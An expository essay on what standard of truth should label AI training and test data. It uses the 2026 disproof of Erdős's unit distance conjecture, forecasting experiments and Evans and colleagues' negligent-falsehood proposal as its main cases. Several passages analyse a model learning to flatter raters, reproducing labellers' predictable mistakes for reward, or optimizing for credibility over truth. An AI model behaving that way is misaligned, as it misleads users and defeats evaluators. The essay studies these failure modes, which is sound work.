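# Should truthful AI aim at current evidence, expert consensus, or idealized inquiry?

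## Where a standard of truth enters AI training and testing

Research on truthful AI aims to build AI systems whose statements are true, or at least rarely false. It mostly concerns language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to continue a passage word by word and can therefore answer questions. Developers who want a model to be truthful have to tell true statements from false ones when they train it and when they test it. For many everyday questions, nobody argues about how to do that. For a disputed claim in economics or an unproved conjecture in mathematics, somebody has to choose a rule, called a truth standard. The four serious candidates are the facts themselves, the evidence available at the time, what the relevant experts agree on, and what inquiry would conclude if people carried it as far as it could usefully go. Developers can easily adopt one of these standards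 without noticing, because all four give the same answer on easy questions.

### How a label becomes a reward

A model that has only read text has learned to imitate what people write, mistakes included. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that would tell users that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Developers therefore add a further stage of training, which in outline runs like this:

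1. The model produces a statement, usually an answer to a question, and often several different answers to the same question.
2. The statement gets a label: true, false, a probability, or "not settled". A person may read the answer and judge it. A program may compare it with a reference document, or check it directly, as a proof checker does with a proof.
3. The label becomes a number, the reward, for instance 1 for "true" and 0 for "false".
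4. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a high reward become more likely and answers with a low reward less likely.

A test of truthfulness uses the same labels without the adjustment. The labels form an answer key, and the model's score is the share of its answers that match.

The world enters this loop only at the second step. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward for asserting a statement $S$ is

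$$E[\text{reward} \mid \text{assert } S] = P(\text{the labeller marks } S \text{ as true}),$$

and the truth of $S$ matters only so far as it affects the labeller. Suppose the labels are right 97% of the time. On the other 3% the training pushes towards the falsehood, and a model good enough to predict the labeller's mistakes earns more by reproducing them than by correcting them.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) similarly point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that "accuracy" often means agreement with a dataset that somebody has designated as the "ground truth". They add that training on human ratings brings in the raters' opinions and can teach a model to flatter. They mainly criticize regulators who treat accuracy as truth, but the criticism applies to any answer key, even a carefully made one.

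### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Truthfulness is easy to confuse with honesty, which is a match between what a system says and what it believes. Evans and colleagues separate the two, and add a third property, with three implications that hold for every statement $S$:

- Truthful: if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true.
- Honest: if the system states $S$, then it believes $S$.
- Undeluded: if the system believes $S$, then $S$ is true.

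An honest system says only what it believes, and an undeluded system believes only what is true, so a system that is both must be truthful. No other pair of these properties guarantees the third. For example, a truthful and undeluded system could still state a truth that it doesn't believe. Evans and colleagues still count a system as truthful or undeluded if it is rarely wrong, but they keep honesty strict because they think a fully honest AI may be possible. They also note that a system with no beliefs that never says anything satisfies all three standards, so developers have to reward answering as well.

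Evans and colleagues would rather aim for truthfulness than for honesty alone, for two reasons. First, honesty tests compare an AI system's statements with its beliefs, and for many systems nobody has a good account of what those beliefs are. Second, if training rewards a falsehood and also punishes dishonesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion.

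Choosing truthfulness over honesty as the standard means that checking a system requires knowing the facts instead of the system's beliefs. Evans and colleagues concede that nobody has full knowledge of the facts and that every mechanism for judging them will make errors. An error in the answer key has much the same effect as the incentive they worry about, because it rewards the system for stating a falsehood, and a system also trained to be honest will tend to end up believing it.

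### Three questions behind one label

A single word, "true", on an answer key can stand in for the answers to three separate questions.

Evans and colleagues take a deliberately thin view of what makes a statement true, on which the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. On this view, a statement's truth does not depend on evidence, experts or rewards.

Whether an assertion is justified depends entirely on the evidence for it, so a justified assertion can still be false. If a traveller reads in the timetable that a train leaves at nine and says so, the statement is justified even if the operator has cancelled the train without notice. Someone who guesses that the train was cancelled would be right without justification. Evans and colleagues account for this distinction by aiming their proposed rules at "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system could feasibly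 have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false.

And what does the training reward? It rewards the label, whatever the labeller went by.

Developers can tell whether they have trained a model to track facts, evidence or labellers only from questions on which these three policies give different answers. All three would agree that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level, because the statement is true, any physics textbook gives the evidence, and any competent labeller will mark it true, so even a million questions like this one would not distinguish the policies.

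The standards give different answers on two kinds of question, which can overlap. A question is contested when informed people disagree about the answer, as they do about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. The label may then depend on which economist the developer hired. A question is unsettled when current evidence does not decide it, even if nobody is arguing about it. A labeller who must still write "true" or "false" is guessing, and the model learns to guess the same way and sound confident.

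Jones and Bergen (2024) remark in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that the truth status of many claims has changed over the years, and that researchers' notion of what is true is always provisional. This is a fair warning to anyone writing an answer key, but it doesn't distinguish changes in the facts from changes in judgments about them. Some claims do change from true to false, such as claims about who holds an office. For many others, the fact stayed the same and the judgment changed. The clearest examples of this are in mathematics, where facts cannot change.

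### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row yield $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid yields about $2n$ (OpenAI, 2026, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*). Erdős found that a suitably rescaled grid does better, with $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. As $n$ grows, the exponent approaches 1 very slowly, and the count grows only slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

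By early 2026 there was still a gap between the lower bound on the number of unit distances, given by Erdős's grid, and the upper bound of about $n^{4/3}$, proved in 1984. Some further evidence favoured the conjecture. *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms* (Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, 2023) studies other ways of measuring distance in the plane and proves that for almost all of them, $n$ points have at most $n\log_2 n$ unit distances, well within Erdős's bound. But ordinary distance need not behave like a typical one. The same paper recalls an unusual distance for which the count reaches the order of $n^{4/3}$. It also notes that colouring the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour takes four colours for most distances but at least five for the ordinary one. The paper describes the planar question as still wide open.

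Mathematicians nevertheless leaned strongly towards believing the conjecture. The best testimony is in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians who examined the disproof. They write cautiously in the introduction that "perhaps most experts" believed the conjecture, while Noga Alon, a leading figure in the field, calls it the common belief. Timothy Gowers recalls giving a quite low probability to its being false and thinks others did too. The conjecture implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many different distances $n$ points must produce. Other mathematicians had nearly proved that second conjecture, so Gowers thought a proof of the first seemed likely to follow. Thomas Bloom reports that Erdős never stopped believing the conjecture, although he offered \$500 for an answer either way.

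All this is recollection after the event, and none of it comes from a poll. Three of the nine say they had known little or nothing about the problem beforehand, so the testimony rests mainly on Alon, Bloom and Gowers. It is also less independent of Erdős than it looks. Bloom thinks that because Erdős believed the conjecture, most people who worked on it tried to prove it, and few seriously tried to disprove it. If he is right, eighty years without a counterexample is weaker evidence for the conjecture.

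In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The proof, in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, shows that for some fixed $\delta > 0$ there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, so the exponent no longer falls back toward 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős's grid comes from the numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. The new construction replaces this number system with a sequence of richer ones of increasing degree $f$, each of which supplies many steps of length exactly one. The proof arranges the system's numbers in a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, cuts out a bounded piece, and projects it onto the plane, where every such step between two points of the piece becomes a unit distance. The piece holds $n \le e^{Bf}$ points and gives at least $\tfrac12 n e^{\gamma f/2}$ unit distances, with $B$ and $\gamma$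 fixed positive numbers. Because the number of points is at most exponential in $f$ and the gain per point is also exponential in $f$, the gain is at least a fixed positive power of $n$.

The labelling of this proof illustrates, on a small scale, the loop described above. An AI grading program first assessed the model's answer and reported high confidence that it was correct. OpenAI's researchers studied it closely only after that, followed by outside mathematicians. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, soon showed that the exponent can be as large as 1.014 and noted that both the stronger and the weaker version of Erdős's conjecture were false. Computer checks followed in June. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a complete disproof of the 1946 version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Three AI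 systems wrote it in one working day, following a shorter argument by the mathematician Levent Alpöge. *Beyond the Library* (2026) covers OpenAI's own, stronger theorem in 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming two older results.

If a test contains the statement "Erdős's unit distance conjecture is true", the right label depends on which of the four truth standards the test uses. Under two of them, it also depends on the month.

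| Truth standard | Label in April 2026 | Label in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The facts themselves | False | False |
| Evidence available at the time | Not settled, leaning true | False |
| Expert consensus | True, if the belief of most experts is enough; not settled, if they must agree that the question is closed | False |
| Idealized inquiry | False | False |

The entry for idealized inquiry is "false" in April because inquiry pursued long enough would have found the disproof. It was probably not far off. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that a group with their combined expertise would have found a counterexample a month earlier if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they later spent on the AI's proof, though nobody had a particular reason to ask.

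The table gives each label as its standard defines it, not as a careful person would have written it in April. Someone labeling by the facts, or by the outcome of idealized inquiry, would have had to estimate from that month's evidence and opinions, both of which pointed to "probably true". A real answer key might well have drawn on a reference source instead. A March 2025 copy of the website Erdős Problems lists the question as "OPEN", and in April 2026 Bloom still included it in a list of the ten best open Erdős problems.

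These choices determine what a model would have learned. Suppose that in April it answered, "This is an open problem, and most specialists expect the conjecture to hold." Under the evidence standard, that answer deserved full marks. If the model had instead said flatly, without proof, that the conjecture was false, only a labeller who somehow knew this would have rewarded it, and the reward would have been for a guess.

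## Aiming at the facts themselves

The most direct truth standard is whether things are as a statement describes them. It rests on what philosophers call the correspondence account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell came to hold around 1910 that a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. In later versions, a fact has things and their properties as its parts, a proposition (the content of a belief or assertion) has a similar structure, and the two correspond when the same parts are in the same places. If the singer Samuel Ramey sings, there is a fact with Ramey and singing as its parts, and the belief that Ramey sings is true because it matches that fact.

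Nobody has fully explained this matching, and it is harder to explain for more complex sentences. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points does essentially better than his grid. This claim is general and negative, so either there are general and negative facts for such claims to match, or correspondence is a more complicated relation than the Ramey example suggests.

### Tarski's schema and the deflationary view

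In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski proposed a test for definitions of truth that sidesteps the matching problem. A satisfactory definition for a given language has to imply every sentence of the form

$$\text{"}S\text{" is true if and only if } S.$$

The left side of the schema mentions a sentence, such as "snow is white", and the right side uses it to talk about snow. Tarski had to restrict the schema because it implies that "This sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true. He solved this by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language, so that no sentence could be about its own truth.

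Deflationists hold that the schema is all there is to truth. On their view, calling "snow is white" true adds nothing to saying that snow is white. The word "true" is still useful for endorsing statements without repeating them, as in "everything the witness said is true". Correspondence theorists also accept the schema but think it needs explaining. They say the sentence is true because snow is white, and not the other way round.

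Evans and colleagues adopt a thin view of truth that requires only the schema, so people with quite different philosophies of truth can share it. This seems right for their purpose, because someone checking whether a train left at nine will consult the same records whichever theory is correct.

But the schema only sets the goal. To label $S$, a developer still has to find out whether $S$, which was the original problem. Under this standard, the unit distance conjecture was false in both April and June 2026, but in April nobody was in a position to know it was false.

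### Where an outcome settles the label

For some statements, developers can wait for an event that settles the matter, or bring one about. A forecast resolves when its date arrives. Scientists can check a prediction about a protein from the AI system AlphaFold by running the relevant lab experiment, as Evans and colleagues note. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to AI research. A model predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks, and the label comes from trying both. In mathematics, a checker such as Lean settles a statement once somebody has written a proof or disproof in its language.

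People still have to read the instrument or the news report and confirm that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the English one. But they don't have to judge how plausible the claim is.

### Why a scoring rule rewards real credence

An event either happens or doesn't, but the best forecast is usually a probability. Developers therefore need to grade probabilities against outcomes, and they want a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its real credence, or degree of belief. The most common is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the reported probability $q$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

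Suppose the model's credence is $p$. With probability $p$ the event happens and the penalty is $(1-q)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it doesn't, and the penalty is $q^2$. The expected penalty is

$$L(q) = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

where multiplying out gives the second form. The term $p(1-p)$ is the same whatever the model reports, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only at $q=p$. So the best report is the real credence, and the cost of misreporting grows with the square of the distance.

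Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between report and outcome, the expected penalty is $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$. At $p=0.7$, this is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so a model would learn to report 1 instead. Under the Brier score, the expected penalties for the same two reports are 0.21 and 0.30.

A developer never sees the model's credence, but the same formula describes the effect of training. When the model cannot distinguish between the claims in a large group, and a share $p$ of them are true, the average penalty for giving each one probability $q$ is again $L(q)$. Training therefore pushes $q$ towards $p$, and the model becomes calibrated, meaning that a share $p$ of the claims it gives probability $p$ are true.

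However, the derivation does not require the labels to be correct. If people supply the labels, and $m$ is the probability that a labeller will mark the claim as true, then the expected penalty is $m(1-q)^2+(1-m)q^2$ and the best report is $q=m$. Suppose the evidence supports a claim only to degree 0.3, but 90% of labellers would call it true. The expected penalty is 0.45 for a report of 0.3 and 0.09 for a report of 0.9, so training pushes the model towards 0.9. A calibration check with the same labels would not reveal the problem. Hiring more labellers doesn't help either. If the developer uses the majority verdict of five labellers chosen at random, the majority will say "true" more than 99% of the time, and the best report rises to 0.99.

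### Predicting experiments

One way around this problem is to take labels from results instead of opinions. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built an early test of this kind, BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. It consists of 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each paired with an altered version that reports a substantially different result. The test-taker has to pick the original. For a language model, the researchers counted the version it rated more probable as its choice.

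Luo and colleagues report that fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, against 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. The human figure rose to 66.2% when they counted only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an item. Both models and neuroscientists were right more often when they were more confident. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods as well. Further training on two decades of neuroscience articles improved one model's score.

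But BrainBench treats the result reported in a published abstract as the correct answer, and a single study can be noisy or fail to replicate. A model could score well by learning what neuroscientists tend to report. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench. That doesn't make the predictions less accurate, but it is a reason not to treat a high score as a sign of humanlike scientific reasoning.

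The link between confidence and accuracy may also depend on the test. *SciPredict* (2026) has 405 prediction tasks from recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry. The models it tested were right about 20% of the time however confident they were, while human experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered predictable. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests more recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra. It hides each laboratory outcome until the model has committed to a prediction, so the model cannot look up or remember the result.

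### Training on resolved forecasts

Training takes far more outcomes than laboratories can easily provide, but the news supplies them in bulk. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-as-Label* that forecasts don't need annotators to label them, because the outcomes become known with time. Their method improved the Brier score of one open model, Qwen3-32B, by 27% and halved its calibration error.

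The procedure is easiest to follow in a later experiment by much the same group. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model receives only information from before a cutoff date, reasons about it, and gives a probability. A separate resolver determines the outcome from later news, and a proper scoring rule computes the reward from the forecast and the outcome. The resolver has no access to the forecast or the reasoning, so the model cannot increase its reward by being persuasive.

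The table compares three experiments. The first, from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), used questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The third, from *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the model search for its own evidence and had it forecast each event on several dates.

| Experiment | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score before and after | For comparison |
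|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 (14-billion-parameter model) | 10,000 from Polymarket, then about 100,000 generated ones | 1,265 | 0.215 → 0.190 | OpenAI's o1: 0.202; market prices: 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, August 2026 (GPT-OSS-120B) | 7,076 | 965 | 0.186 → 0.165 | Always answering 28.5%, the share of "yes" outcomes: 0.204 |
| Ye and colleagues, October 2026 (GLM-4.5-Air) | 1,028 events | 230 events | 0.731 → 0.626 | Equal probability for every option: 0.771 |

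The third row sums squared errors over all the options of a question, so its scores can't be compared with those in the other two rows. The gains are moderate. In the 2025 experiment, the trained model beat o1, a much larger model, but was still well behind the market.

Ye and colleagues prove that a model's expected shortfall splits into two parts. The information gap is the difference between what all the evidence available on that date supports and what the evidence the model found supports. The reporting gap is the difference between what that found evidence supports and what the model reports. Even a model that closed both gaps would be uncertain about most events until their outcomes were known. So even when the labels are facts, this kind of training teaches a model to report what the evidence supports.

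Single outcomes are also a poor training signal. If an event with a 10% chance happens, a forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, while the correct forecast of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81. The correct forecast reliably has the lower average error only over many questions. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe outcome rewards as sparse and high in variance, and warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize whatever happened.

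The training algorithm can also undo the effect of the scoring rule. A popular algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by the spread of rewards within the group, which depends on the outcome. Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, this division replaces the correct probability $p_k$ of each outcome $k$ with a target proportional to $p_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of rewards if $k$ happens and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose an event has probability 0.8 and the model's answers are close to 0.8. With the Brier score, the rewards vary four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the target becomes $2/(2+0.125)$, or about 0.94, and it rises further as the model's answers approach it.

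This fits what Turtel and colleagues found in 2025. With the standard algorithm, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times in one press appearance. When they dropped the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

A more mundane problem is that training questions can leak their answers. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models write about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles. At one stage more than 40% of the questions contained their own answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet and granting the reward once they have. Accuracy generally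 rose over eight days of this training.

### The objection from credibility

Some critics extend the problem with labellers to truthfulness standards in general. They argue that a standard meant to require truth can only require a favourable verdict from whoever certifies AI systems or rules on complaints. A system that reliably gets such verdicts is credible, but not necessarily truthful. Because optimizing for credibility is the easiest way to pass, strong training will favour credibility over truth wherever the two differ.

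The critics worry most about falsehoods that almost everyone believes and wants to believe. A company whose AI contradicted one would face an outcry, and the evaluators would probably share the belief. Because people also expect an AI to be consistent, it would have to accept more falsehoods to support the first. Calling the AI "truthful" would then lead users to trust it too much.

Evans and colleagues concede much of this, which is why their rules target only negligent falsehoods. Under their proposal, evaluators would mark many judgments as provisional and keep revisiting them, and could reverse a penalty if the statement later turned out to be true. They would also permit a system to make an unpopular claim, even that the Earth is flat, if it included enough caveats.

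The critics object to both halves of this remedy. Control over what AI systems may say is valuable, so it will tend to go to the powerful, who may have little interest in correcting themselves. A caveat can also mislead. If a system that obviously knows a subject well says it has no idea whether some claim about it is true, users will take that as evidence against the claim. The first objection is serious, and nothing in the proposal of Evans and colleagues guarantees that an evaluating body would stay honest.

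Outcome labels allow a better, though partial, reply to the critics. They are right that a resolver's record of an event is not the event, but the size and pattern of the errors matter. Chandak and colleagues checked their labels by giving a model the source article along with each question, and its answers matched the labels 95% of the time. Suppose a resolver gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random. For an event with probability 0.3, the best report becomes $0.3\times0.95+0.7\times0.05=0.32$. This distortion is small compared with the earlier example, where the labellers taught the model to report 0.9. Errors that follow from a shared belief are more serious than random ones, because a model can learn to predict and repeat them.

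So the objection is strong only for questions whose outcomes we don't observe. For those, the developer still has to ask people, unless a model that has learned from the outcomes of other questions is also reliable on these.

### From questions that resolve to questions that don't

Evans and colleagues call this the simplest hope, but they think it is very unclear whether it would hold. Nobody can test it directly, because researchers can't score a model's response to a question without a known answer. They can only train the model on one kind of question and test it on another kind that also has known answers.

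The most encouraging result comes from Chandak and colleagues. After training on forecasts alone, their model was better calibrated on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning that don't involve forecasting. Its forecasts for events as late as 2028 also contradicted one another less, improving by 44% on a measure of whether a bettor could exploit the inconsistencies. However, consistency is a weak substitute for truth, because a set of probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong throughout.

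A model's calibration can also improve without its discrimination improving, meaning its ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers trained a model on two domains and tested it on a third. Calibration carried over, but discrimination did not. Half the claims in that study were true, so a model that answered 0.5 every time would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. The trained model may have carried over little more than a suitable level of caution. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) is more negative, reporting that signals of confidence in a model's internal activity did not transfer stably between factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics.

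The gap between training and use is probably wider than in any of these experiments, because developers choose training questions that are easy to settle. Turtel and colleagues excluded every question without an unambiguous answer, and the questions they kept resolved within 7 to 90 days. Chandak and colleagues discarded 60% of their candidate questions as invalid, most often because the article did not clearly settle the answer. These decisions are sensible, since a bad label is worse than none, but they remove the contested and unsettled questions on which the choice of truth standard matters, including any that will never resolve.

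Human forecasters face the same difficulty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones, such as when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. It also cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'.

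Developers can still make some use of outcomes on a contested question by finding narrower predictions that resolve. The claim "a higher minimum wage reduces employment" has no resolution date, but developers can check a forecast that "restaurant employment in this state will be lower a year after the increase." A model's good record on such forecasts is some reason to trust its next one. Someone still has to judge how far a few such results support the general claim, since employment may have fallen for other reasons.

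## Judging statements by the evidence available now

Under the evidence standard, a developer judges a model's statements by how well the evidence available now supports them. For example, no single event will settle whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, but economists have published many studies of the question, and a labeller can assess how strongly those studies support what the model said. The labeller doesn't need to know whether the statement is true.

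If $K$ is what is known when the model makes its statement, the label for a claim $S$ is the probability $P(S \mid K)$ instead of 1 or 0. These labels are less noisy than outcomes because a lucky or unlucky result doesn't affect them. But the model inherits the evaluators' mistakes, as with any labels that people supply.

### Finding negligent falsehoods

In 2021, Evans and colleagues proposed a procedure for judging statements this way. It is meant to catch negligent falsehoods, which are statements an AI system should have recognized as too likely to be false. Evaluators would use it to certify systems before release and to rule on complaints afterwards. Evans and colleagues expected that practical experience might invalidate parts of the procedure.

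The evaluators first work out what the statement claims. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. Because the purpose is to keep listeners from being deceived, the evaluators weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. If 90% of listeners would think of height, and accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the height reading scores 1, the volume reading scores 0, and the statement scores 0.9. When a statement makes several claims, such as a forecast for two cities, the evaluators split it up and judge each claim in the context of the earlier ones, which also exposes contradictions.

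The evaluators next estimate how likely each claim is to be false, using everything known by the time of the evaluation, including facts discovered after the system made the claim. Sometimes this is easy. If a system predicts the weather in a particular place on a particular day next year, the evaluators can compare the prediction with the usual weather for that place and date. The risk of falsehood they accept depends on the subject and on how confidently the system stated the claim. A claim that is 60% likely to be true can still fail if the system presented it as certain.

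A likely falsehood is negligent only if an AI system could have recognized it at the time. That may have been impossible because the system lacked the relevant information or because the topic was too difficult for the AI of its day. Evans and colleagues would have evaluators compare the system with other systems, because a company could escape blame by deploying a system that seemed weak if each system were judged by its own abilities. In their example, an AI that sells hats says that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all other sales systems would have said something more accurate about the same hats, even "I don't know".

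This comparison fails in a niche with only one kind of system. It also fails when all the systems have the same incentive and therefore make the same false claims. Systems trained on much the same text could share its misconceptions too. Evans and colleagues offer an alternative, which is to train a varied group of benchmark systems to predict the evaluators' accuracy scores. If $g(S)$ is the evaluators' score, $b(S)$ the benchmark's score and $t$ a threshold, then $S$ is a negligent falsehood when

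$$g(S) < t \quad \text{and} \quad b(S) < t.$$

They make an exception for probabilities. Suppose the evaluators give an event a probability of 0.2, the benchmark systems give it 0.6, and the system under evaluation gave it 0.4. That system's forecast was not negligent, because it was closer to the evaluators' probability than the benchmark was. Under either method, the standard rises as AI improves, so a mistake that was once excusable can later count as negligent.

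The last step is to keep verdicts open to revision. Evaluators would re-examine provisional judgments and reverse penalties that turn out to be mistaken. They could also watch prediction markets and reopen a case when the odds change. They would avoid relying heavily on precedent, so that one bad ruling doesn't deter every later system from repeating a claim that may be true.

A thorough investigation, with expert panels and published reasons, would be far too expensive for every statement, so Evans and colleagues suggest several tiers. Cheap software would predict what a full investigation would conclude, and evaluators would investigate fully only when the prediction was very uncertain or somebody was willing to pay. Most labels would then be predicted verdicts, and a model trained on them would learn the software's errors as well as the evaluators'.

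To measure a whole system, evaluators would average over many statements, but in a plain average, many half-truths can count for more than an outright lie. One proposal is to score each claim's badness as $(1-\text{accuracy})^a$, where a larger $a$ puts more weight on severe falsehoods. Two claims of accuracy 0.5 count as much as one claim of accuracy 0 when $a=1$, but it takes eight when $a=3$.

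The procedure assumes that the evaluators understand each topic at least as well as the system does. If they can't check a claim, they must either penalize it and lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, or accept it and let the system lie freely. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a group of human experts outperforms AI on almost all questions, but that is no longer a safe assumption in mathematics.

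### Questions the evaluators cannot settle

Even with unlimited time, evaluators may not know what probability to assign. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment. People confidently reach opposite conclusions about this, and may do so without making an obvious error.

For such questions they suggest penalizing overconfidence and allowing any claim that is cautious enough. A system that flatly states "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" commits a negligent falsehood. It may instead say that minimum wage laws don't seem to reduce employment substantially in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently. A system that leans the other way may say so with the same caution, so the evaluators don't have to take a side.

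A system that follows this rule can still be informative, because many smaller questions relevant to the large one have clear answers. It can report what surveys of economists have found, or summarize the main arguments on each side. Evans and colleagues compare it to a knowledgeable journalist whom anyone can question. The system could cherry-pick what it reports, but they think users can reduce this bias by asking follow-up questions.

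They also distinguish an unconfident claim from a probabilistic one. Someone who has considered all the relevant evidence and says that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is making a probabilistic claim, but very confidently. The listener would conclude that there is little point in looking further. Similarly, a person may assign a probability of 0.5 both to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim in a field they have never studied, but an hour's reading could change only the second probability. A caveat can convey this difference, which a percentage alone would hide.

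But under this rule, a less confident statement is always less likely to count as a negligent falsehood, so a system trained only to avoid such falsehoods would do best to hedge everything it says. Evans and colleagues compare the result to the long terms of service that almost every customer ignores. They expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to choose systems that use fewer. That may happen, but this remedy depends on the market, and users can't easily tell whether a statement without caveats is well-founded or reckless.

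Developers can also reward directness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Suppose these earn $1$, $r$, $0$, $-h$ and $-w$ points, with $0<r<1$ and $0<h<w$. A model with credence $p$ in its answer expects $p-(1-p)w$ points if it speaks confidently and $pr-(1-p)h$ if it hedges. Speaking confidently is better when

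$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{w-h}{1-r}.$$

With $r=h=0.5$ and $w=2$, the model should stay silent when its credence is below 50%, hedge between 50% and 75%, and speak plainly above 75%. Raising $w$ to 5 extends the hedging range to 90%. OpenAI publishes only the ranking, so the credence at which a model should drop its caveats depends on the numbers someone chooses in training.

OpenAI adds the rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. Following this rule would remove many caveats. OpenAI also says the model should normally use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", and give percentages only on request. These phrases are easy to read, but each covers a wide range of confidence levels, so a tester can't check their calibration as precisely as that of percentages.

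The ranking works only where someone can sort answers into right and wrong. For questions about the minimum wage, an evaluator has to judge instead whether the model expressed as much confidence as the evidence supports.

Evans and colleagues also rely on agreement more than the name "evidence standard" suggests. Their rule for unsettled questions depends on knowing which questions are settled, and they count a question as settled mainly when the vast majority of those who investigate it thoroughly consider it uncontroversial. They suggest that a system could be required to state the consensus position whenever it disagrees, since a caveat alone may not protect users from skilled deception.

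### Whether evidence fixes a single credence

Judging whether a statement expresses the right degree of confidence is simplest if the evidence supports exactly one. Philosophers who accept the uniqueness thesis think this is true for every claim and every body of evidence. Permissivists think two people with the same evidence can sometimes rationally have different degrees of confidence in a claim.

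In *Epistemic Permissiveness*, Roger White (2005) argues for uniqueness with a thought experiment about a trial. Suppose a juror believes that the evidence permits a rational person to conclude either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. The juror could weigh the evidence carefully, or could swallow a pill that produces one of these two beliefs at random. Either way the juror ends up with a belief the evidence permits, so weighing the evidence seems no better a route to the truth than taking the pill. Since weighing the evidence is obviously better, White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

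Miriam Schoenfield (2014) replies in *Permission to Believe* that people have different standards for how much various kinds of evidence count. A juror who trusts their own standards expects them to lead to the truth more often than a pill would, and can still accept that someone with other standards is rational. The disagreement depends on whether that trust is arbitrary, and a defender of uniqueness will ask why the juror should trust these standards over others the juror admits are just as reasonable.

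The disagreement affects labels in practice. Suppose two economists read the same new study and agree that its results are four times as likely if a minimum wage reduces employment as if it doesn't. One thinks of labour as a market like any other, and began with a credence of 0.5 that a minimum wage reduces employment. The other thinks many employers have the power to hold wages down, and began with 0.1. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their starting odds by four, so they end at 0.8 and about 0.31. Neither made a mistake in handling the study. According to the uniqueness thesis, at least one of them started with the wrong credence, given what they knew before, but there is no generally accepted method for finding the right one.

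If a developer uses both economists as labellers and trains on squared error, the model minimizes its error by reporting the average, about 0.55, a view neither economist holds.

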